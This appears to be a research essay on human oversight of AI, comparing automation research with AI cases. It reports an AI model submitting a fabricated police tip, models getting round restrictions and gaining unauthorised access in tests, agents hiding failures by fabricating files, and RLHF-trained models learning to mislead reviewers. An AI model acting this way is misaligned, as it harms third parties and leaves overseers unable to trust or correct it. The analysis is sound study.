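Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking. A driver who uses satellite navigation and still decides where to go is offloading.

In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some had no AI. The others could consult ChatGPT, which the experimenters had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

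Participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people often give anyway, and many who followed it would probably have made the same mistake without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of how much harm the wrong advice did.

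According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the three experiments had 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave report that the pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when participants could earn rewards and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know, which earlier research had not measured. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because a language model trained mostly on text would probably get these wrong, and the one they used almost always did.

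In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the AI's answer appeared without being requested, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%. In another experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. They consulted the AI less often and were right more often, but in that experiment they still declined to answer only 2% of the questions when they had access to the AI.

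This matters for oversight because "I don't know" is often the most useful thing an overseer can say. Admitting it leads a nurse to phone the pharmacist or a lawyer to order the original document.

Both sets of experiments allow a rough estimate of *a*. In the formula, a person is right on (1 − a)(1 − h) of the cases in which the AI is wrong, so

a = 1 − (share correct when the AI is wrong / share correct without AI)

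| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was wrong | Estimated a | Share of questions on which people consulted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 45.8% | 31.5% | 0.31 | 53% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, films, nothing at stake | 28% | 10% | 0.64 | 91% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, films, money at stake | 33% | 17% | 0.48 | 82% |

These estimates include people who never asked the AI. If it didn't affect those people and they were otherwise much like the rest, *a* was between about 0.6 and 0.7 when people did ask. The value of 0.7 in the worked example is therefore high but realistic for this kind of task. The equivalent figure was only 0.35 among the dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, who had answered first and could see the AI's sources.

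The participants may have had good reason to trust the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain their results, since the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that and may reasonably have expected an AI to know about films. Three newer models that the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. Wharton Executive Education (2026) makes a similar point about Shaw and Nave's work, noting that deferring may be entirely rational where AI is more accurate than people. Both sets of experiments show how much people lose when their trust is misplaced, but provide less evidence on whether they should have trusted the AI.

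Ganapini and colleagues argue that cognitive surrender is just a new name for deference. Patients accept a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and they expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same wrong answers would mislead people about as much. Shaw and Nave's experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so the objection remains unanswered. Whether it is right makes little difference to how many errors people miss, though people can consult an AI on far more questions than they could ask a doctor.

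### Whose idea was it?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in the post and in a survey immediately afterwards. The study didn't measure how long the change lasted. Even a brief change would matter to someone who drafts an assessment with an AI and then signs it, though they could compensate if they knew which of their thoughts came from the AI.

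Ganapini and colleagues describe experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which interacting with a biased AI made people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements more biased. The effect was larger than when people interacted with each other, and participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

A feedback loop can amplify a small human bias. Suppose 55 people in 100 call an ambiguous face sad. An AI trained on their answers, and rewarded for matching the majority, may call it sad every time. People who see the AI's verdict may start to call such faces sad more often, and their answers may become training data for the next version. An overseer in this loop would take the AI's biased verdict as confirmation of their own.

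People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they lose access to it, as Vicente and Matute reported in 2023 from a simulated medical task with a biased AI. In the formula, this means their *h* had risen on the cases where the AI was wrong. If, for example, *h* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on those cases, a reviewer who then works without AI (*a* = 0) will miss 50 of 100 errors instead of 20.

Ganapini and colleagues take these results as signs that AI becomes part of a person's cognitive architecture. Ordinary learning could explain them equally well. A student taught a wrong rule also keeps using it after the lesson, but we don't conclude from this that the teacher has become part of the student's mind. The larger effect in Glickman and Sharot's experiments might arise because an AI is more consistent than a group of people, or because participants trusted it more. Under either explanation,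 an overseer would miss the same errors.

Ganapini and colleagues also cite the "AI ghostwriter effect" as evidence that people absorb the AI's contribution without noticing, but it points the other way. Draxler and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2024, found that people do not feel they own a text an AI has written, yet name themselves as its author. People who don't feel that a text is theirs seem to know quite well where it came from, even if they don't tell anyone else.

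People may find it harder to separate their own competence from a machine's when they work with one. Ganapini and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, which found that searching the internet for explanations inflates people's estimates of their own knowledge. Shaw and Nave's participants rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% with access to AI and 65.3% without. Their accuracy was only about five points higher with AI, averaged across the puzzles where the AI was right and those where it was wrong. Both groups were overconfident, the group with AI by about six points more. That difference is much smaller than the one for the film questions, where people without AI judged their chances almost exactly and people with it were badly wrong.

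### What co-regulation would have to show

These participants used an unfamiliar AI for a handful of questions, and the experimenters had arranged for it to be confidently wrong. Defenders of symbiosis can therefore reply that this was not a partnership. Gutoreva and colleagues want systems that show where information comes from, express uncertainty, let people compare sources and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high. Such an AI might have said it couldn't tell the colour of the uniform.

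They can also point out that a pair may do well even if the person catches few errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a person working alone is wrong in 20%, and the person adopts 70% of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The person's error rate falls to 9.5%, although they now miss 76% of the AI's errors. This is a good reason to use the AI, but not to count the person as a safeguard, since adopting every answer would reduce the error rate further, to 5%.

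So far, co-regulation looks more like supervision with better displays than an alternative to supervision. Most of the features that Gutoreva and colleagues recommend would also appeal to someone who believes in supervisory control. A source helps only if the person opens it, and a prompt to verify works only if the person has some independent way of verifying.

Mutual regulation could also lead a person and an AI that keep adjusting to each other to settle on a shared mistake, just as two people who set their watches by each other will agree on the time even if both watches are slow. Each would take the other's agreement as evidence of being right. Correcting the mistake requires information from outside the pair.

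The AI may also be adjusting towards a goal the person doesn't share. Ganapini and colleagues use the term "cognitive colonisation" for an AI that has become part of someone's thinking while it serves a company's objectives, such as keeping people engaged. They present this as a theoretical idea that no experiment has yet isolated. Still, the analogy with Licklider's partnership doesn't cover this possibility, because in his partnership people set all the goals, at least in the early years.

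Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has not been directly validated, and they suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled. One is mutual information, or how much the AI's decisions reveal about the person's. For yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, it is 0 bits if the two sets of decisions are unrelated and 1 bit if the person always agrees with the AI.

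That measure can't distinguish good judgement from imitation. Suppose the AI answers 95% of such questions correctly. An expert who also gets 95% right, with independent errors, will agree with it 90.5% of the time. Someone who copies its answer to 81% of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest will agree with it equally often. Mutual information is about 0.55 bits for both, but the expert misses 5% of the AI's errors and the copier misses 90.5%. The other proposed measure, how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, has the same problem unless the researchers know which suggestions were wrong.

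A convincing test would therefore need planted errors. Researchers could randomly assign people to work for some months either as close partners of an AI or as separate reviewers of its output, with the same AI and kind of work in both groups. They would plant the same errors for everyone, including some omissions, and count how many each group caught. At the end, everyone would look for similar errors without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistakes. If Gutoreva and colleagues' proposal is right, people in well-designed partnerships should catch at least as many errors as the reviewers do. If the partners only finish more work, or agree with the AI more often, the experiment will have shown that the partnership is productive but not whether it is safe.

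## Where the comparison with cockpits and control rooms fails

Until someone runs an experiment like that, much of what people believe about overseeing AI will rest on research with older machines. That research is a good guide only where overseeing AI is like overseeing those machines. A shipping accident in 1995 and a false police tip in 2026 help show the differences. In both cases, a log contained evidence of an error long before anyone acted on it.

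### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at 12:03 on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose within an hour. The satellite signal dropped out at 12:52, returned briefly, and disappeared for good at about 13:12.

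The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions and stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted sideways at about half a mile an hour. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

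An attentive officer had plenty to check:

| Source | What it showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver's display | The letters "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position | All the watch officers said they did not see them |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system separate from GPS | The ship's true position | The second officer regarded it as a backup, and the NTSB found that nobody was deliberately comparing the two |
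| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | The alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero, so it stayed silent |
| Buoys marking the route to Boston | The wrong buoy in place of the first, and no sign of the second | The chief officer did not confirm the first by eye, and the second officer told the captain he had seen the second |
| Lookouts | Unexpected lights from about 20:30, and later blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
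| Automatic log | A course jumping between 197° and 0°, while the ship was steering about 336° | No officer acted on it |

Two other checks seemed independent but weren't. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the two positions always matched. An alarm was also supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the signal failed, both devices calculated the position from the same speed and heading, so their results matched while the ship drifted.

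Comparing the GPS position with the Loran-C receiver's would have shown whether the GPS position was wrong. Near Bermuda the two normally differed by up to a mile. If the drift was steady, the gap would have grown suspiciously large within a few hours, leaving more than a day to correct the course.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in the form as an invented witness who remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page.

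Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police system had marked the tip as spam, and nobody there had read it. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit a form.

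A person watching the test could have seen the problem without instruments, because it was obvious that the page was about a real killing and that the model had made up the sighting. But nobody was watching, and the model submitted the form without stopping for approval. An overseer who checked only whether the model had obeyed the list of rules might also have allowed the submission.

The police were in a much worse position to catch the error. A detective who opened the tip would have seen a short message with no name or contact details, which is what a real anonymous tip might look like. The information that exposed the error was in Anthropic's logs, but the people who could most easily have recognised it weren't looking.

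*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this kind of error alongside three others. In those, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on the pages it could fetch. Anthropic reports that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The false tip had little impact because the police spam filter caught it.

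Reading the logs takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A search for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models did, flagged 9.2 million of them. At one minute each, reading the flagged transcripts would take 77 people a year. Someone who read 10,000 of the 481 million at random would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of finding any of the four incidents.

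Anthropic therefore had Claude review the flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unknown incidents such a review would miss. An earlier search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the transcript with the fourth incident.

### What an overseer can check against

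An officer can measure a ship's position, but deciding whether a model should have submitted a form takes judgment. Someone has to decide whether a false sighting counts as "destructive", and people would disagree about milder cases, such as a made-up answer to a customer survey. That makes these errors harder to catch than a wrong position. Some other AI work is easier to check than anything on a ship's bridge, such as a formal mathematical proof, where a computer can verify every step.

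Most AI users also have fewer independent sources to check against. Asking a chat assistant to check its own answer has the same flaw as the Royal Majesty's position alarm, because the check isn't independent. Asking a different company's model is better, but both models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. A lawyer who opens the original contract, or an accountant who looks at the bank statement, has a more independent check, closer to the ship's Loran-C.

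One advantage of AI agents here is that a company can keep a complete record of their actions. That record is more reliable than the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. The record makes an error easier to find afterwards if someone searches it. The Royal Majesty's automatic log contained clear evidence of the GPS failure for more than 30 hours, but no one acted on it.

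### Failures nobody planned for

A GPS receiver can fail in fairly few ways, and its makers had provided a warning for this one. An AI agent can take almost any sequence of actions, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers cannot list every failure in advance because they build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. This makes errors harder to catch, because an overseer doesn't know what symptom to look for.

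But older automation can also fail in ways nobody planned for. When a loose cable cut off the Royal Majesty's GPS signal, the receiver marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark, because they expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blank data or stop updating its position. An ordinary fault became dangerous because the two companies had made different assumptions.

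Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who ran the nuclear control room experiment, argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that their field thinks about failure too narrowly. Their taxonomy separates simple malfunctions from failures that arise from how automation fits together with other equipment, its design and the organisation using it. Most laboratory experiments have tested something like simple malfunctions. The false tip belongs in the second category because nothing broke. The model could use the form, the website accepted the tip, and the instructions didn't rule it out.

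The reliability of older automation also tends to vary less. The Royal Majesty's GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thinks this may have convinced the officers that they no longer needed a second source. An AI system's accuracy varies from one kind of question to another and can change when the company releases a new version.

An AI's reliability varies from one subject to another, which could make people more watchful. In the engine monitor experiment, participants caught far more of the monitor's misses when its reliability varied, but they had a gauge that showed each miss. Someone who asks a chat assistant about tax and then about medication may get no sign that the second answer is less reliable. Varying reliability therefore probably makes AI errors harder to catch, except where users soon find out which answers were wrong.

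### Training, time and second chances

Pilots, ships' officers and reactor operators need a licence, while most people who use AI at work do not, and many have had no training in how it fails. This should make them worse at catching errors, but the difference is smaller than it seems, because licensed operators can also have little training in the automation they use. The Royal Majesty's officers were qualified sailors, but none had worked with an integrated bridge system before joining the ship. The second officer learned to use it during three weeks of on-the-job training, with no exam.

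AI users often know exactly what they wanted, which partly makes up for how little they may know about AI. A person who asked for a flight on Tuesday will notice a booking for Wednesday. No user could have caught the false tip this way, because the model had made up the task itself.

Either setting can give the overseer more time to react. The Royal Majesty drifted for 33 hours, but once it swerved unexpectedly at about 22:20, its crew had only five minutes to prevent the grounding. An agent can submit a form in less than a second, but a designer can make it wait as long as the overseer needs, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Claude could have left the completed police form on the screen overnight. Errors in AI work are therefore easier to catch in time if the system pauses before acting, and almost impossible otherwise.

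Many AI errors are also easier to undo. It took five tugs and almost a day to refloat the Royal Majesty, but a writer can delete a bad paragraph at once. Submitted forms and sent emails are harder to undo, and an overseer may not know which click is final. In a test that Novaknown describes, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times it submitted the form by mistake, apparently because it expected a confirmation page to follow. A person watching might have made the same assumption.

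### Overseeing a more capable system

Bainbridge thought it made little sense to ask an operator to check a computer that makes better decisions than the operator does. In navigation this is less of a problem than it seems. GPS works out a position far better than a ship's officer can, but the officer can still tell from a lighthouse that the GPS position is 17 miles out.

A modern AI system may be better than its overseer at most parts of a task, including judging whether the result is right. Someone reviewing its legal argument may have nothing independent to check it against, whereas a ship's crew can check their position by sighting a lighthouse. This makes errors harder to recognise, and the difficulty grows as systems improve.

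Mica Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), a sequel to Bainbridge's paper, describes five ironies. The first is that AI still needs oversight because it is not intelligent enough for many of the jobs people give it. But the more capable and adaptive it becomes, the harder it is for people to understand it, see its limits and biases, and make up for its weaknesses. People also find it harder to judge how far to trust an AI that communicates naturally.

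These arguments come from theory and earlier research, and the first is already dated because AI systems have become much more capable since 2023. That progress makes the other ironies more pressing because, if Endsley is right, the more capable a system is, the less well people will understand it.

A more capable AI can still make errors that are easy to see, though. Any adult who read the false tip in Anthropic's logs would have understood what was wrong with it. An AI can program better than its overseer and still make a mistake on a police website that the overseer would recognise immediately.

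### Training on human approval

Developers commonly have people rate a language model's answers or choose between them, and then train the model to produce answers that people prefer. This training has no real counterpart in a cockpit. Engineers don't adjust an altimeter to show the readings pilots prefer. If they did, its remaining errors would tend to be the ones pilots found believable.

The Royal Majesty is a distant parallel. Its GPS signal was sometimes unreliable, which made the map on the radar screen jump and usually set off an alarm. After the company moved the antenna a few months before the accident, the crew complained much less. Investigators later found that the antenna cable ran where people could trip over it, though they couldn't establish why it had come loose. The company was trying to fix a real fault, but the crew's satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the new arrangement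 was safe.

Training on approval turns this kind of risk into a systematic pressure. Let *q* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *T* the share of right answers that reviewers approve, and *F* the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval rate = qT + (1 − q)F

If a model is right 60% of the time, and reviewers approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 70%. Training could raise that to 78% by making the model right 76% of the time. Training could also raise it to 78% without improving accuracy, by making the wrong answers convincing enough that reviewers approve 60% of them. The developer would see the same approval rate in both cases, but in the second, reviewers would catch only 40% of the errors instead of 60%.

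Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found something like the second case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer or program was correct.

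After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Some wrong answers cited invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some faulty programs passed the tests people tried on them.

The experiment shows that training on approval can make errors harder to catch, but it can't show how often this happens in current systems. The models were far weaker than today's, and the people judging them had little time. For tasks whose results a computer can check automatically, developers can also train a model on those checks instead of on approval.

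Later research supports part of the worry, as it suggests that users' approval is an unreliable sign of quality. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which AI models took users' side more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did this most. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that in some real conversations with Claude, users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably. Unlike Wen and colleagues, neither study measured whether training on approval had made factual errors harder to spot.

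Training could reduce the catch rate even if it made no answer more persuasive. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, half conspicuous and half subtle. Reviewers catch 80% of the conspicuous errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50 in all. If training eliminates exactly the errors they caught, 10 conspicuous errors and 40 subtle ones remain. Reviewers with the same skill would catch only 16 of those 50, so the catch rate would fall from 50% to 32%.

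### Can tired approvals train worse systems?

Mitchell and colleagues propose that poor oversight could make itself worse. An alert overseer might question an agent's plan that a tired one approves because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts careless approvals as successes along with careful ones, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and simplified plans. These are easier to approve without thinking, so overseers will scrutinise the next round even less.

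The formula shows why approvals from tired reviewers are poor training data. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the approval rate by *T* − *F* percentage points, which is half a point for the alert reviewers above. If tired reviewers approve 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, the increase is only a tenth of a point, so the model gains much less from being right.

The loop, however, occurs only when tired reviewers have stopped checking the substance but still react to style. A reviewer who approves everything does not reward persuasiveness, because a clumsy explanation works as well as a polished one. If a reviewer instead approves 95% of plans that read smoothly and 70% of those that don't, whatever their merits, the approvals reward only smooth writing.

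This feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues combine findings about fatigue, flattery and training in a position paper, but they do not test the whole cycle. There is reasonable evidence that people scrutinise requests less over time, and Wen and colleagues showed that models can learn during training to exploit weak evaluation. It is less clear how much developers train their agents on approvals from ordinary work. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training one copy of a model on approvals from the start of people's shifts and another on approvals from the end, then counting how many of each copy's errors fresh reviewers miss.

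Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk, that an agent learns which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice. It could then choose plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem. A faulty GPS receiver may mislead its crew, but it cannot adapt to what they check. If agents did this, an overseer could no longer assume that the errors they found were typical of the ones they missed.

### Will people adapt, or AI stop needing oversight?

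Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will get used to AI agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Following a many-step plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging one document. They also argue that AI is changing too quickly for people to catch up, and cite research in which training models to reason better made them more likely to invent or misuse software tools.

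The comparison with search engines is their best point. They also cite people's own reports of struggling to pay attention, and measurements of brain activity during essay writing, but neither shows that the difficulty will last. Experienced users of coding agents have already changed how they monitor these agents, but nobody knows whether they catch more errors as a result. Adapting is also hard for overseers who never hear about the errors they missed.

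Another objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people intend (alignment). Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also think some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs.

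The legal requirement shows only that organisations must provide oversight, not that it works. Better alignment would also reduce the number of errors, which would make checking each output less valuable. But Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger argument that developers can't tell from people's approval alone whether alignment has succeeded, because people will approve of a system's outputs both when it is safe and when its errors have become too convincing to notice. They conclude that developers should compare approvals with independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system.

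They add that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people. This weakens human feedback as a corrective, as they say. It also weakens their proposed loop, since tired people would have less influence on training. But the AI giving the feedback could still have learned to prefer the same fluent, confident answers.

### Which findings carry over

Some findings about older automation apply directly to AI, and others need adjusting. In this table, "unsupported" means there is too little evidence to assume a finding holds for AI, though it may turn out to hold in some settings.

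| Finding or assumption from older automation | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People check a usually reliable system less as time goes on | Transfers | Testers blocked fewer planted dangerous commands later in a session |
| People accept wrong advice when evidence against it is available | Transfers | Online workers missed most errors that broke rules shown on their screens |
| A check that uses the same inputs as the system cannot reveal a fault in those inputs | Transfers | The same logic applies when a model reviews its own work |
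| People lose skills they stop practising | Transfers in altered form | Beginners can learn less when they use AI, but results for experienced doctors conflict |
| Varying reliability keeps people alert | Transfers in altered form | AI's reliability varies, but users often cannot see when it has fallen |
| More automation makes it harder to recover from a breakdown | Transfers in altered form | AI often gives a wrong answer instead of stopping, so people must first notice the failure |
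| Frequent false alarms make people ignore real ones | Transfers in altered form | With needless permission requests, ignoring the warning means approving the action |
| Licensed operators with independent instruments can serve as a safeguard | Unsupported | Most AI users have no comparable training or instruments |
| The errors people miss resemble the ones they catch | Unsupported | Training on approval can remove the errors people notice and leave the rest |
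| Catch rates from flight and plant simulators predict catch rates for AI | Unsupported | The tasks, the failures and the people are too different |

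## Designs meant to keep people able to catch errors

An overseer can miss an error because they don't look, don't recognise it, or no longer have the skill to judge it. Designers have tried to fix each of these problems by giving the person more of the work or by making checking easier. Most of their experiments tested people over minutes or hours, so they are better evidence that a design can help than that it still helps after a year.

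### Returning the task to the person

People may monitor a machine better after briefly doing its work by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using three 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight like the one in the engine monitor experiment. One group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took over, and in a control group nobody did.

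All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that were given a manual period detected significantly more after it. *Adaptive Automation*, a review by O'Hara and Higgins (2020) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, someone who had been catching 30% of failures would then catch about 50%.

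O'Hara and Higgins found no other direct test of whether this method helps people notice failures. But Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) had tested it with 60 participants in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* and found no significant benefit. Only one of their five groups worked without a period of manual control. If the groups were equal in size, that group had 12 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

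Someone or something also has to decide when to hand the task over. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, let students' brain signals switch a steering task between manual and automatic. This did not improve performance, though students prone to complacency had better situation awareness. In a second experiment, students could press a button to automate the steering for ten seconds. They managed their other work less well than students who had no control over the switching, and reported a higher workload.

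Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that the 24 US Army aviators in their experiment kept a better understanding of the situation when handovers were voluntary than when the system imposed them. This result may differ from Bailey's because Bailey's students had to keep pressing a button to get any help.

Taking, giving up or resuming control also requires effort each time, which is why *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* calls regular switching a problematic long-term strategy. The effort is small for a set of engine gauges, but a developer who takes over a half-written program from an AI agent first has to work out what the agent has done.

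### Asking for fewer approvals

Requiring approval does not by itself make people check. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) in which students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended repairs, and the third carried out the repairs once the student approved. When the advice was wrong, students followed it about half the time, whichever aid they had.

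Asking people to approve fewer requests might work better, if they read a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 requests a day and its user reads ten of them closely, or 5%. A filter then lets routine requests through and passes on only 20, which include 90% of the dangerous ones. If the user still reads ten, their chance of reading any given dangerous request rises from 5% to 45%.

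On these assumptions, any filter that does better than chance helps, because even a random selection of 20 requests would include 10% of the dangerous ones and leave the user no worse off. The drawback is that nobody sees the dangerous requests the filter approves. The AI classifier that now reviews Claude Code's actions by default is a filter of this kind, and how much it helps oversight depends on whether users read the requests that still reach them.

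### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can go on. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. Participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. The experimenters made the AI overlook the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

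| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The probability of adopting a wrong answer (*a* in the earlier formula for lost independence) was about 0.84 when the suggestion appeared at once and 0.45 with the forcing designs. That is a large improvement, but people using the forcing designs still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

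The forcing designs hardly changed accuracy across all meals. With them, participants caught more of the AI's errors but made less use of its good advice. Judging by the figures, when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with a forcing design.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but wanted to use them almost as much as the ordinary designs (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), a difference that could be due to chance.

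People's preferences were also a poor guide to what worked in a more recent experiment. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental load, but users thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both seemed no better than asking one, and possibly worse.

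A company that chose between such designs by asking its customers could therefore pick the wrong one. These questions also fit into ordinary work more easily than a separate first decision, because the AI can do its part beforehand.

### When explanations help

An AI's explanations are meant to help people spot bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested this on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. For the reviews, people judged whether the writer's opinion was positive or negative. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so copying it gave them no advantage. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words that most influenced the answer.

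Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. With beer reviews, for instance, people were right 89% of the time when shown only the AI's confidence and 88% when also shown an explanation. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more willing to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, people were more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

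On the book reviews, by contrast, people did about 5% better with an explanation when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so those working with the AI may have noticed its mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They gave 340 people mazes with four exits and an AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

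The drawn route made no difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, it made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, because following a line is much easier than solving a big maze. Further experiments found less overreliance when a right answer earned more money and when the explanation was easier to follow. A drawn line, for example, is far quicker to check than a list of turns ("left, up, right") for the same route.

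*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) states the general rule that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. This fits the cost-of-checking rule, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. A good explanation reduces the effort of checking (*c*) or raises the chance that a check reveals an error (*d*). A merely persuasive one makes the person think an error is less likely (*p*), so they have less reason to check.

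Suppose an AI recommends a drug dose and shows the patient's weight and the dose per kilogram. A nurse can compare the weight with the chart and redo the multiplication in seconds. If the AI writes only that the dose is "appropriate for this patient's clinical profile", the nurse has to read the explanation but can't use it to check the dose.

Fok also thinks that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives. The mazes were unusually easy to check because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. A language model can support a wrong answer with an argument that has no such obvious flaw.

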